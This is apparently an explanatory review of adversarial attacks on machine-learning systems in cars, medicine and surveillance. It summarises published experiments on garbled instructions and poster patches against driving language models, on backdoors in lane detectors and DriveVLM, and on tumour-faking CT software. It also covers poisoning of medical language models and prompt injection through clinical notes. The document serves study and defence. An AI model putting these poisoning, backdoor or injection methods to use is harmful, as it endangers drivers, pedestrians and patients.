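Wang and colleagues tested what happens after a car detects a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and removed the sign. After waiting up to a minute, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

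To defeat such a car, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are m separate moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

hiding a real sign: pᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of 20 moments has only about a 12% chance of working at all 20, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment has about an 88% chance of working at least once.

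Real moments are not independent, because consecutive frames look much alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Hiding attacks should therefore do somewhat better than the formula predicts, and fake signs somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula to re-score the three hiding attacks at ordinary town speeds, against research networks that the attacker knew fully.

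| Hiding attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The inventors of SIB also designed a fake sign. Its success rate, estimated by the same method, was 87.6% against known networks and 64.2% against unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, so their road test covered only the kind of attack that memory makes harder. A fake speed limit or stop sign could make a car brake without warning.

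Sign memory can't be the only reason the cars resisted attacks. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each test began roughly 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding it in any given second would hide it for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The attacks might therefore succeed more often at normal speeds than they did in these tests.

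Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by each brand, although they tested only one model per brand. Their results are still the best available evidence on commercial sign readers, and they show that an attack's success on research networks poorly predicts its success on the road.

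### Garbled instructions for NVIDIA's driving models

Traditional driving systems are modular, with separate networks for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. In an end-to-end system, a single model or group of models turns sensor data into a driving decision. Some of the newest end-to-end systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a short text instruction, writes out some reasoning (for example, that the car should slow down to keep its distance), and produces a path for the car to follow.

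NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 work this way. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked both models through the text instruction alone, leaving the camera images unchanged. The attack changed capital letters, scrambled words and added wrong characters, but kept the instruction's meaning recognisable.

Researchers tried up to 100 garbled versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The attacks changed some part of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in up to 89% of scenes, but moved its planned path more than a metre further from the correct one in only 34%.

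Next they let the models drive through 50 simulated clips. They garbled the text at random at every step, without searching for a version that worked. An attack on the path succeeded if the car's distance from the correct route exceeded its distance with clean text by more than a set amount over a stretch of time. These attacks succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on reasoning succeeded in up to 62% and 44%, respectively. The path was easier to disturb here than in the recorded scenes, probably because errors build up. A car that drifts slightly gets a different view at the next step and may drift further.

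Most of these deviations did not end in a collision. Garbled text caused about three or four extra collisions for Alpamayo 1, depending on the attack. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, so the effect of garbled text on it is harder to judge.

The models mostly ignored malicious instructions that were spelled correctly, so the garbling itself seems to have caused the errors. Changes in the models' written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the driving path. Sometimes the path changed a lot when the reasoning hardly changed, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss some dangerous errors.

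A simple text filter cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% in the recorded scenes and added almost no delay. The filter converts the text to lower case, strips out odd characters, and replaces misspelled words with the closest match from a short list. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the filter, for instance by swapping in wrong words that are on the list.

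These attacks also require a way to alter the text inside the car, which a person at the roadside doesn't have. But speech-recognition errors could garble an instruction without any attacker, so the results are more worrying as evidence of unreliability than of vulnerability to sabotage.

### Posters at the roadside

Anyone who can rent or tamper with an advertising panel could attempt a patch attack. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model advise accelerating while a pedestrian was on the crossing. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it advise turning right, into a concrete barrier.

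They designed the patches without access to gradients, using about 6,000 queries for each. The models gave the attacker's unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch in view, and in 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row on average, or at least three seconds, so requiring several frames to agree would not have filtered them out.

The patches also affected whether the models' output mentioned the pedestrian. Output from Dolphins did so in 92.3% of ordinary frames but only 21.2% of attacked ones. LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but contained unsafe advice in 68.4%, so for some frames it must have included both a mention of the pedestrian and advice to accelerate.

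In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to know which model a car uses. They made patches for each of the three models and tried them on the other two. The patches kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness. Attacks transferred far less well in Wang and colleagues' tests on real cars, but the three models here are research systems that were tested on the same simulated scenes through the same single camera.

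Other attacks alter the camera images digitally. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly invisible changes that disrupted several end-to-end driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The attacker needs gradients from part of the model and a way to change the images before the model receives them. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports that altered driving videos fooled Dolphins, a model trained on driving, 46–47% of the time, compared with 84–97% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model. Training on driving may therefore help models resist the attack. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's description of the scene, which need not affect how a car drives.

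Simulation leaves several questions open. Printing shifts a poster's colours slightly, and sun, rain, dirt and the car's camera change them further. To make their patches robust, Fernandez and colleagues varied the position by only five pixels and the brightness by 10%, much less than a poster would undergo in a day outdoors. They also measured the advice the models gave rather than how often the car crashed. They argue that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, but acknowledge that CARLA can't capture all the complexity of the real world and call for tests on a closed course. The results on commercial sign readers are a good reason to wait for those tests.

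### Backdoors in lane detection

The BadNets experiments showed that a Post-it note could trigger a backdoor in a sign classifier. Lane detection is harder to attack because the network outputs line positions instead of a class, so the attacker has no label to switch.

Han and colleagues solved this by redrawing the lane boundary in some of the 3,626 training pictures so that it bent the wrong way. They also pasted a trigger into those pictures, a pair of traffic cones placed close together near the edge of the next lane, one upright and one on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers found no such arrangement in the usual datasets. The table shows the average angle between the correct direction and the direction the detected lane would send the car when the cones were present.

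| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned pictures | 100 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

A car heading 20° off course moves about 3.4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, for every 10 metres it travels. Poisoning 20 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set, was almost as effective as poisoning 100. Without the cones, the poisoned detectors were as accurate as clean ones.

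Someone who checked the pictures could spot a wrongly marked lane, so Han and colleagues also designed poison with correct annotations. Developers usually shrink pictures before training, and common shrinking methods give some pixels far more weight than others. By changing mainly those pixels, an attacker can make a large picture of a right-hand bend shrink into a small picture of a left-hand bend with two cones. The annotator sees the large picture and correctly marks a right-hand bend, but the network trains on the small one. With this poison, the cones shifted the detected direction by 21° to 35°. The attack depends on which shrinking method the developer uses, but there are few, so the attacker could make poison for each.

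The team tested the backdoors on two real vehicles, in a car park and on an ordinary road. When cones stood beside a right-hand bend, the smaller vehicle turned left and hit the trees. Fine-pruning could not remove the backdoor without ruining the detector, and Neural Cleanse and STRIP do not apply because the network has no classes.

An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without cones. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a trigger with no fixed shape, such as mud on the road or dirt on the lens. Their backdoor succeeded about 25 percentage points more often on average than the others they tested. Because mud and dirt are common, they could also set off the backdoor by accident, which would be dangerous but might lead the developer to discover it.

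### Backdoors in driving models that use language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor with two triggers in the model DriveVLM. One trigger was graffiti on a building, which they added to the training pictures with an image generator. The other was a driving instruction translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. When both were present, the larger version of the model gave the attacker's response 90% of the time on average, at poisoning rates from 2.5% to 10%. It never gave that response when it shouldn't have. It also scored slightly better than an unpoisoned model on most measures of ordinary performance, so a routine test would not have raised suspicion.

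A vandal could paint the graffiti, but the second trigger depends on the language used in the car. An attacker could use this to harm only speakers of one language. The experiments used digital graffiti and measured the model's written answers.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe another backdoor that uses faint reflections as its trigger. When the trigger appears, the model writes very long answers, so the car gets them late.

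### Who could poison driving data?

All these attacks require access to training data. Much driving data comes from cars that record their own cameras and sensors, and an outsider can't add pictures to a company's private collection. But developers often pay other companies to annotate their recordings, and Han and colleagues consider a dishonest annotation service or data seller the most likely attacker. Some systems need fewer annotators because they learn by imitation, treating whatever the human driver did as the correct answer. Cao and colleagues expect cars to train shared models through federated learning, which would let a single compromised car contribute poisoned updates.

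Attackers could also poison driving models that use language through the pretrained models they are built on. Dolphins uses CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and captions from the web, and OmniDrive uses the general-purpose language model LLaMA 2. A developer who controls all the driving footage may still inherit a backdoor from poisoned data that someone else collected for a different purpose. The driving experiments did not test this, but backdoors in other models have survived further training on clean data.

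### Maps, extra sensors and planners

A detailed map that lists every stop sign would help against both hidden and fake signs. The four commercial cars apparently didn't use one. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 top-selling brands in the United States offer camera-based sign reading, and for 12 of those they found no evidence that the system combines the camera with a map or any other source. But a map won't show a temporary speed limit at roadworks, so a car that ignored every unmapped sign would ignore that limit.

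Most companies developing self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor, according to Cao and colleagues, though some rely mainly on cameras. Cameras are cheap but can only estimate distance. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is accurate but works less well in bad weather. Radar works well in bad weather but gives a poor image. A printed patch changes colours without changing shapes or distances, so a lidar should still detect the pedestrian at the crossing and the barrier beside the motorway. Lidar is much less help with a misread speed-limit sign, because the number differs from its background in colour rather than shape.

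The protection from using several sensors depends on how the system combines their data, which is called sensor fusion. Suppose the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle. An attacker must then fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian, but causing needless braking requires fooling both. Some systems instead feed all the raw data into one network, so a change to the camera image can directly affect the combined result.

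Attackers can also target several sensors at once. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed an object whose shape kept networks using both camera and lidar from detecting it. A shape, unlike a sticker, affects both sensors. Earlier researchers had tried to dazzle cameras with bright light and to jam ultrasonic parking sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the problems researchers have overlooked.

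A separate planner can also reject any path that runs into a detected obstacle, even if the language model recommends it. With the billboard patch in view, the output of the three models in CARLA still mentioned the barrier in 48% to 58% of frames, so even a check based on that output might have blocked some of the bad turns. A check based on radar or lidar would probably have blocked more.

Cars with driver assistance tend to have fewer of these protections than driverless cars, but they have a driver who can brake. A driverless car has nobody to correct it, so its safety under attack depends on the whole system of sensors, maps and planners. None of the experiments on signs, lanes, text or posters tested the whole system in a commercial driverless car.

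## Can attackers corrupt a medical diagnosis?

Researchers have made medical image classifiers misread almost every picture they altered, and they have fooled radiologists with fake tumours in CT scans. The most effective attacks need access to a hospital's computer network or a close copy of its model. A doctor who looks at the image can often catch an attack that changes only the model's answer, but an attack that changes what the image shows is much harder to catch.

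### Who would attack, and why?

Someone who submits a medical image may well want a particular answer, whereas few drivers want their own car to misread a stop sign. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) base their argument in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* on this conflict of interest. In the United States, doctors and hospitals send insurers claims containing codes for diagnoses and treatments, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to pay. Many providers already bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, a practice called upcoding.

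Some of this behaviour falls short of fraud. Finlayson and colleagues cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. The society recommended billing instead for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen which codes to include based on how the insurer will respond.

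Finlayson and colleagues expect the same incentives to lead people to manipulate images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A fraudster might first send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that each photograph came from the right patient, the fraudster could switch to adversarial noise. Similarly, if a regulator used an algorithm to measure tumours, a drug company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), describes how an insurer could make mildly diseased eyes look healthy to a classifier to avoid paying for surgery.

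The 2018 paper explains why a fraudster might use adversarial noise instead of falsifying the record or sending somebody else's image. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substituted image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones or searching for duplicates. The patient's own image with adversarial noise added would pass both checks. A fraudster could also alter only borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

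This answer assumes that the insurer checks whose mole is in the photograph but not whether the file was altered after it was taken. Sam Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) offers a more convincing answer. Many doctors would hesitate to send a fake image, for legal and moral reasons, but would feel comfortable rotating a photograph or picking the most favourable of several. If each photograph of a harmless mole independently had a 10% chance of being labelled malignant, a doctor who took ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one with that label. Photographs of the same mole are alike, so the real gain would be smaller, but this method requires no knowledge of machine learning.

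Finlayson also conceded that attacks on images were not very realistic in 2019, having found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals. Upcoding is good evidence that the motive exists, but it is also evidence that people with that motive have easier methods than changing pixels.

### Attacks on eye, chest and skin classifiers

The 2018 team trained three classifiers on public images to show that the attacks were technically possible. One detected diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in photographs of moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet.

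The team attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD and with visible adversarial patches. They repeated both attacks using a separately trained surrogate of the same design. As a control, they made ordinary patches from the real images the classifier had labelled most confidently. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Attack | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
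| PGD, made on the classifier itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, made on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, made on the classifier itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the attacker could choose the diagnosis. The ordinary patches did much less harm, so covering part of the image does not explain the low accuracy.

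Medical images may be easier to attack than road signs because hospitals take them from standard positions under controlled conditions. The 2018 paper suggests that an eye doctor could stick an adversarial patch on the camera lens. The patch would then be in every photograph when it was taken, so checking the file for later changes would not reveal it. However, the team added its patches digitally, so the lens attack remains untested.

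### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. They attacked networks for the same three tasks, with full knowledge of the networks. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, PGD cut accuracy to zero on the eye and chest tasks and to 0.43% on the skin task. They say attacks on ordinary photographs often need more than 8/255.

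The comparison is unfair because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer. On ImageNet, the attack had to reach one class out of 1,000, whereas an attack on a two-class medical network has only one boundary to cross. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack also needed only about 1.5/255 on average even on ImageNet, far less than 8/255.

Ma and colleagues do have some evidence for a real difference. They plotted how the loss changes around individual images and found that it rises much more steeply around medical ones. They attribute this to using very large networks, designed to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, on simple medical tasks. They also found that some medical images have texture over large areas, which gives an attacker more sensitive pixels to change.

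Ma and colleagues also found the attacks easy to detect. A simple detector that used the network's internal features had an AUC (area under the curve) of at least 98.6% on every attack and dataset. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On ordinary photographs, similar detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. The researchers suggest that attacks on medical images disturb large areas outside the diseased part, which produces unusual features inside the network.

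But Ma and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which had already defeated ten earlier detection methods, so there is little reason to expect their detectors to stop an expert. The detectors would still be useful against a fraudster with a downloaded attack program.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

The 2018 team's surrogates had the same design and ImageNet starting point as their targets. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested attacks by outsiders with less similar surrogates. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, with a perturbation budget of about 2.5/255.

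The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that the network scores a diseased image above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. All the networks in the table started from random weights.

| Attacker's surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
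| Different design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many different patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Attacks did much less damage when the surrogate had a different design from the target and was trained on different patients. But when both networks had started from ImageNet weights, the attack on the eye network lowered its AUC from 0.94 to zero if they shared a design, and to 0.24 if they did not. Starting from ImageNet weights also strengthened attacks on the chest network, but it weakened attacks on the lymph-node network, whose ordinary accuracy it had not improved. Bortsova and colleagues think that networks that benefit from ImageNet training keep more of what they learned from it, and so resemble one another more closely.

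Keeping patient data private therefore gives uneven protection. In another test, a hospital's eye-image network was trained on only about 3,900 private images, and the surrogate was trained on images from other patients. When the hospital's network started from ImageNet weights and had the same design as the surrogate, the attack cut its AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without ImageNet weights, the attack had almost no effect, but the network's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, too low to be of much use to a doctor.

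Bortsova and colleagues also dispute that medical networks are especially easy to attack. In their tests, an outside attacker had to make visible changes to an image before the attack worked very well. On X-rays, even a change of 2.5/255 was faintly visible. A small change to an X-ray is therefore not necessarily harder to see than a larger change to a photograph.

They recommend that developers use custom designs and private data, and disclose less about how they built a system, in addition to other defences. Avoiding public data can reduce performance, since training on ImageNet raised the eye network's AUC from 0.86 to 0.94. The advice also conflicts with the growing use of foundation models, large general-purpose models that many developers adapt to their own tasks. If hospitals adapt an open model, an attacker can start from the same one.

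Vision-language models that read scans and answer questions could have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues also used open models to attack commercial ones, but they used ordinary photographs and captions, so their results do not show how often the commercial models would misdiagnose an X-ray.

### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change the evidence itself. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. Despite the name, these have little to do with adversarial examples. The software works on a small part of the scan at a time:

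1. Choose a place in the lung and cut out a cube 32 voxels wide (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel).
2. Blank out the middle of the cube, 16 voxels wide.
3. Have the network fill the gap so that it fits the surrounding tissue. The version that adds tumours learned from large growths, and the version that removes them learned from tiny harmless ones.
4. Add noise like the scanner's own and paste the cube back.

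Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each examined 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty scans had tumours added, 30 had all their tumours removed, and 20 were genuine. The table also includes results for an AI program based on the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to detect lung cancer.

| | Found cancer in scans with added tumours | Missed cancer in scans with tumours removed |
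|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| AI program | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

On the 20 genuine scans, the four made one mistake in total. Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still fooled them 70% of the time and removed tumours 90% of the time, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 60% and 87%). These percentages are rough because the second trial had only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also suspected tampering in some genuine scans, and a doctor who often raises false alarms may stop reporting suspicions.

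Cruder methods don't work as well. When the team automatically pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. This result partly answers the objection that a fraudster could just falsify an image. A convincing fake CT scan took some skill to make in 2019, although Mirsky and colleagues have since published their code.

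A tampered scan, such as one with an added tumour, is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense, because a network that reports the tumour has read the scan correctly. Adversarial noise instead makes the network misread an X-ray that still shows healthy lungs. Adversarial training can't help against tampering, because even a perfectly robust network would report the added tumour.

Proof that a scan hasn't changed since it left the scanner can help. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues covertly connected a small device to its CT scanner, then intercepted and altered scans as they crossed the hospital's unencrypted internal network. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which has more than 2,000 installations, said encrypting this traffic was not common practice. Scanners could also attach a digital signature to each scan. The standard file format already allows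 this, but the team had never seen a hospital imaging network use it.

Signatures would also expose adversarial noise added after the scan, but not a patch on the lens. An attacker inside the network could instead alter the written report, without any machine learning. But a second doctor who looked at the original scan might notice that the report was false, whereas a false scan would mislead that doctor too.

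### Misinformation in medical training text

An attacker can poison a language model's training text without entering a hospital. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a simulation in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. In one test, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Generating the 2,000 articles they used cost $5.

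Harmful content in the model's output rose by a modest 4.8%, but a buyer who relied on standard language tests would not have noticed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models did as well on those tests as before.

Unlike a backdoor's trigger, false claims about vaccines have to compete with clean text on the same subject, but that text may be a small part of the dataset. If 0.01% of the training text, or 10 million tokens, were about vaccines, one million poisoned tokens would equal a tenth of that amount. Misinformation can therefore be common on one subject even if it is rare in the dataset as a whole.

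*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, says it is impractical for medical experts to screen so much text. It adds that wrong or outdated claims already on the internet can bias a model in the same way, so a developer needs protection even if nobody attacks.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead, using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. If harmful responses were rarer in use than in the test, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. The method works whether or not an attacker planted the error, but it is only as reliable as the graph. Many such graphs are built from published medical papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues,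 in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigate whether an attacker could corrupt the graphs with machine-written text.

Poison can also come from a model that someone else trained. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how clinical researchers often start from shared models, some trained on medical articles and others on patient records with the names removed.

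*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for medical assistants that look up documents or act as agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the model will read. The attack takes effect immediately and requires no gradients or training run. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, a report by HealthManagement, describes a simulation in which such attacks made commercial models recommend unsafe treatments. Both small models and large flagship models were vulnerable.

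### Small datasets and shared training

An imaging network can have a backdoor too. X-rays often carry letters or marks near the edge, so a poisoner could add another small mark as the trigger and label the marked X-rays "healthy" in the training data. The network would then classify any X-ray with that mark as healthy, even if the lungs were diseased. Pang and colleagues also altered both the model and the picture in their attack on a skin-lesion model.

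Medical datasets are often small, which makes them easier to check for poison. The collection that Mirsky and colleagues used has 888 CT scans, so 50 poisoned scans would make up nearly 6% of it, compared with 0.1% of CIFAR-10. Radiologists in the tampering study spent about ten minutes on each scan, so one person could recheck all 888 in about 150 hours. Rechecking would expose many wrong labels, but probably not convincing fakes or poison with correct labels.

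Poisoned examples are harder to filter out automatically when the collection is small, because a rare disease may appear in it only two or three times. A filter strict enough to remove the poison could also remove those patients, and the network would then do worst on the cases doctors find hardest. Specialists also disagree about many diagnoses, so a poisoned label may look like an honest difference of opinion. Training 50 networks on separate scans and having them vote helps little, since a collection of 888 scans leaves only about 18 for each network.

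Hospitals could get more data by sharing it, but privacy rules make that difficult. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without sharing their data, but one dishonest hospital can poison that model. Even if the server limits the size of each change to the weights, the dishonest hospital can send a small harmful change in every round. The server could reject changes that look unusual, but a children's hospital would also send unusual changes because its patients are different.

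### What does a doctor catch?

*Jekyll* (2021), a study of faked medical images, argues that a radiologist defeats ordinary adversarial examples. If noise makes a network report disease in a healthy X-ray, the radiologist can see that the X-ray still looks healthy. This protection is strong when a doctor examines every image and forms an opinion before seeing the network's result. It is weaker in borderline cases, where a doctor may reasonably accept the network's result, and absent when no doctor examines the image. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

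Doctors do less well when the content of the image has changed. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), altering mammograms caused an AI program to misdiagnose 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right. Five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images as fakes. Other evidence can still correct a false scan. If an attacker adds a tumour, a biopsy would find no cancer, but the patient would have had a needless procedure. Removing a tumour is more dangerous, because a patient whose scan shows no cancer may have no further tests.

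Whether someone catches a language model's corrupted answer depends on who reads it. A doctor may recognise a dangerous drug combination, but a patient using a chatbot at home probably won't.

Doctors can discover a large attack by reviewing a small random sample of scans. Suppose a hospital's network clears scans by itself and a radiologist rereads a random 5% of them. If an attacker uses noise to hide disease in 100 scans, the chance that the radiologist sees at least one of them is over 99%. The chance is only 5% if the attacker alters a single patient's scan.

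## Can attackers defeat automated surveillance?

Researchers have hidden people from person detectors with printed clothing and made face-recognition networks mistake one person for another. Most of these experiments tested a single network, and the researchers often had its weights. A real surveillance system may also have several cameras, software that tracks people from frame to frame, and guards. People have also tried to poison face recognition with altered photographs of themselves, but this gives little lasting protection.

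### Three tasks

Evasion and impersonation mean different things for person detection, face identification, and face verification. A person detector draws a box around each person in a picture, for example to raise an alarm when someone enters a closed building. Face identification compares a face with those on a list, such as a police watch list. Face verification checks whether a face matches a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.

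| Task | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | The detector misses the attacker | Does not apply, though an attacker can cause false alarms by making the detector report people who aren't there |
| Matching a face to a list | The system fails to match the attacker to their own entry | The system matches the attacker to someone else's entry |
| Checking a claimed identity | Pointless, because the system turns the attacker away | The system accepts the attacker as the person they claim to be |

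Many face recognition systems use a network to turn each face into a list of features and treat two pictures as the same person if their features are close enough. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but makes evasion, also called dodging, easier, so an operator can't fix both problems by adjusting the threshold.

### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first altered photographs of faces digitally. Changing the pixels on a face by an average of 1.7 on the 0–255 scale was enough for both dodging and impersonation. But printing and scanning a picture introduced an average error of 22.9, which would obscure such a small change. They therefore put much stronger patterns on eyeglass frames, which cost about $0.22 each to print.

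Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera and had full access to two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Dodging worked in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer and network. The table shows the results for impersonation, where each wearer had a randomly chosen target. The last column counts only photographs in which the network's confidence passed a threshold like one an operator might set.

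| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | A male colleague | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. These conditions are more like those at a door with a face scanner than those on a street. Sharif and colleagues note that succeeding once in six attempts could be enough at a door that allows unlimited tries, but probably not in surveillance.

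Dodging may need much less skill. When the team added glasses with random colours to pictures and submitted them to Face++, a commercial service whose weights they did not have, several of the pictures fooled it immediately.

### Hiding from a person detector

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. A detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes around each person and keeps the one with the highest score. If an attack suppresses that box, another takes its place, so the attacker has to lower all the scores at once.

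Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of their body. When they added it digitally to photographs of pedestrians, the popular YOLOv2 detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. They tested a printed patch only informally, on video, where it seemed to work well if the person held it in the right place. The patches did not transfer well to detectors with very different designs.

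Wu and colleagues printed their patterns on sweatshirts and photographed a person wearing them in ten places. The best patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did much worse against other detectors. To find out why printed patterns were weaker than digital ones, the team put small paper patches on printed photographs of people. These flat "paper dolls" did only slightly better than full-size posters, so the team mostly blames the camera and its image processing.

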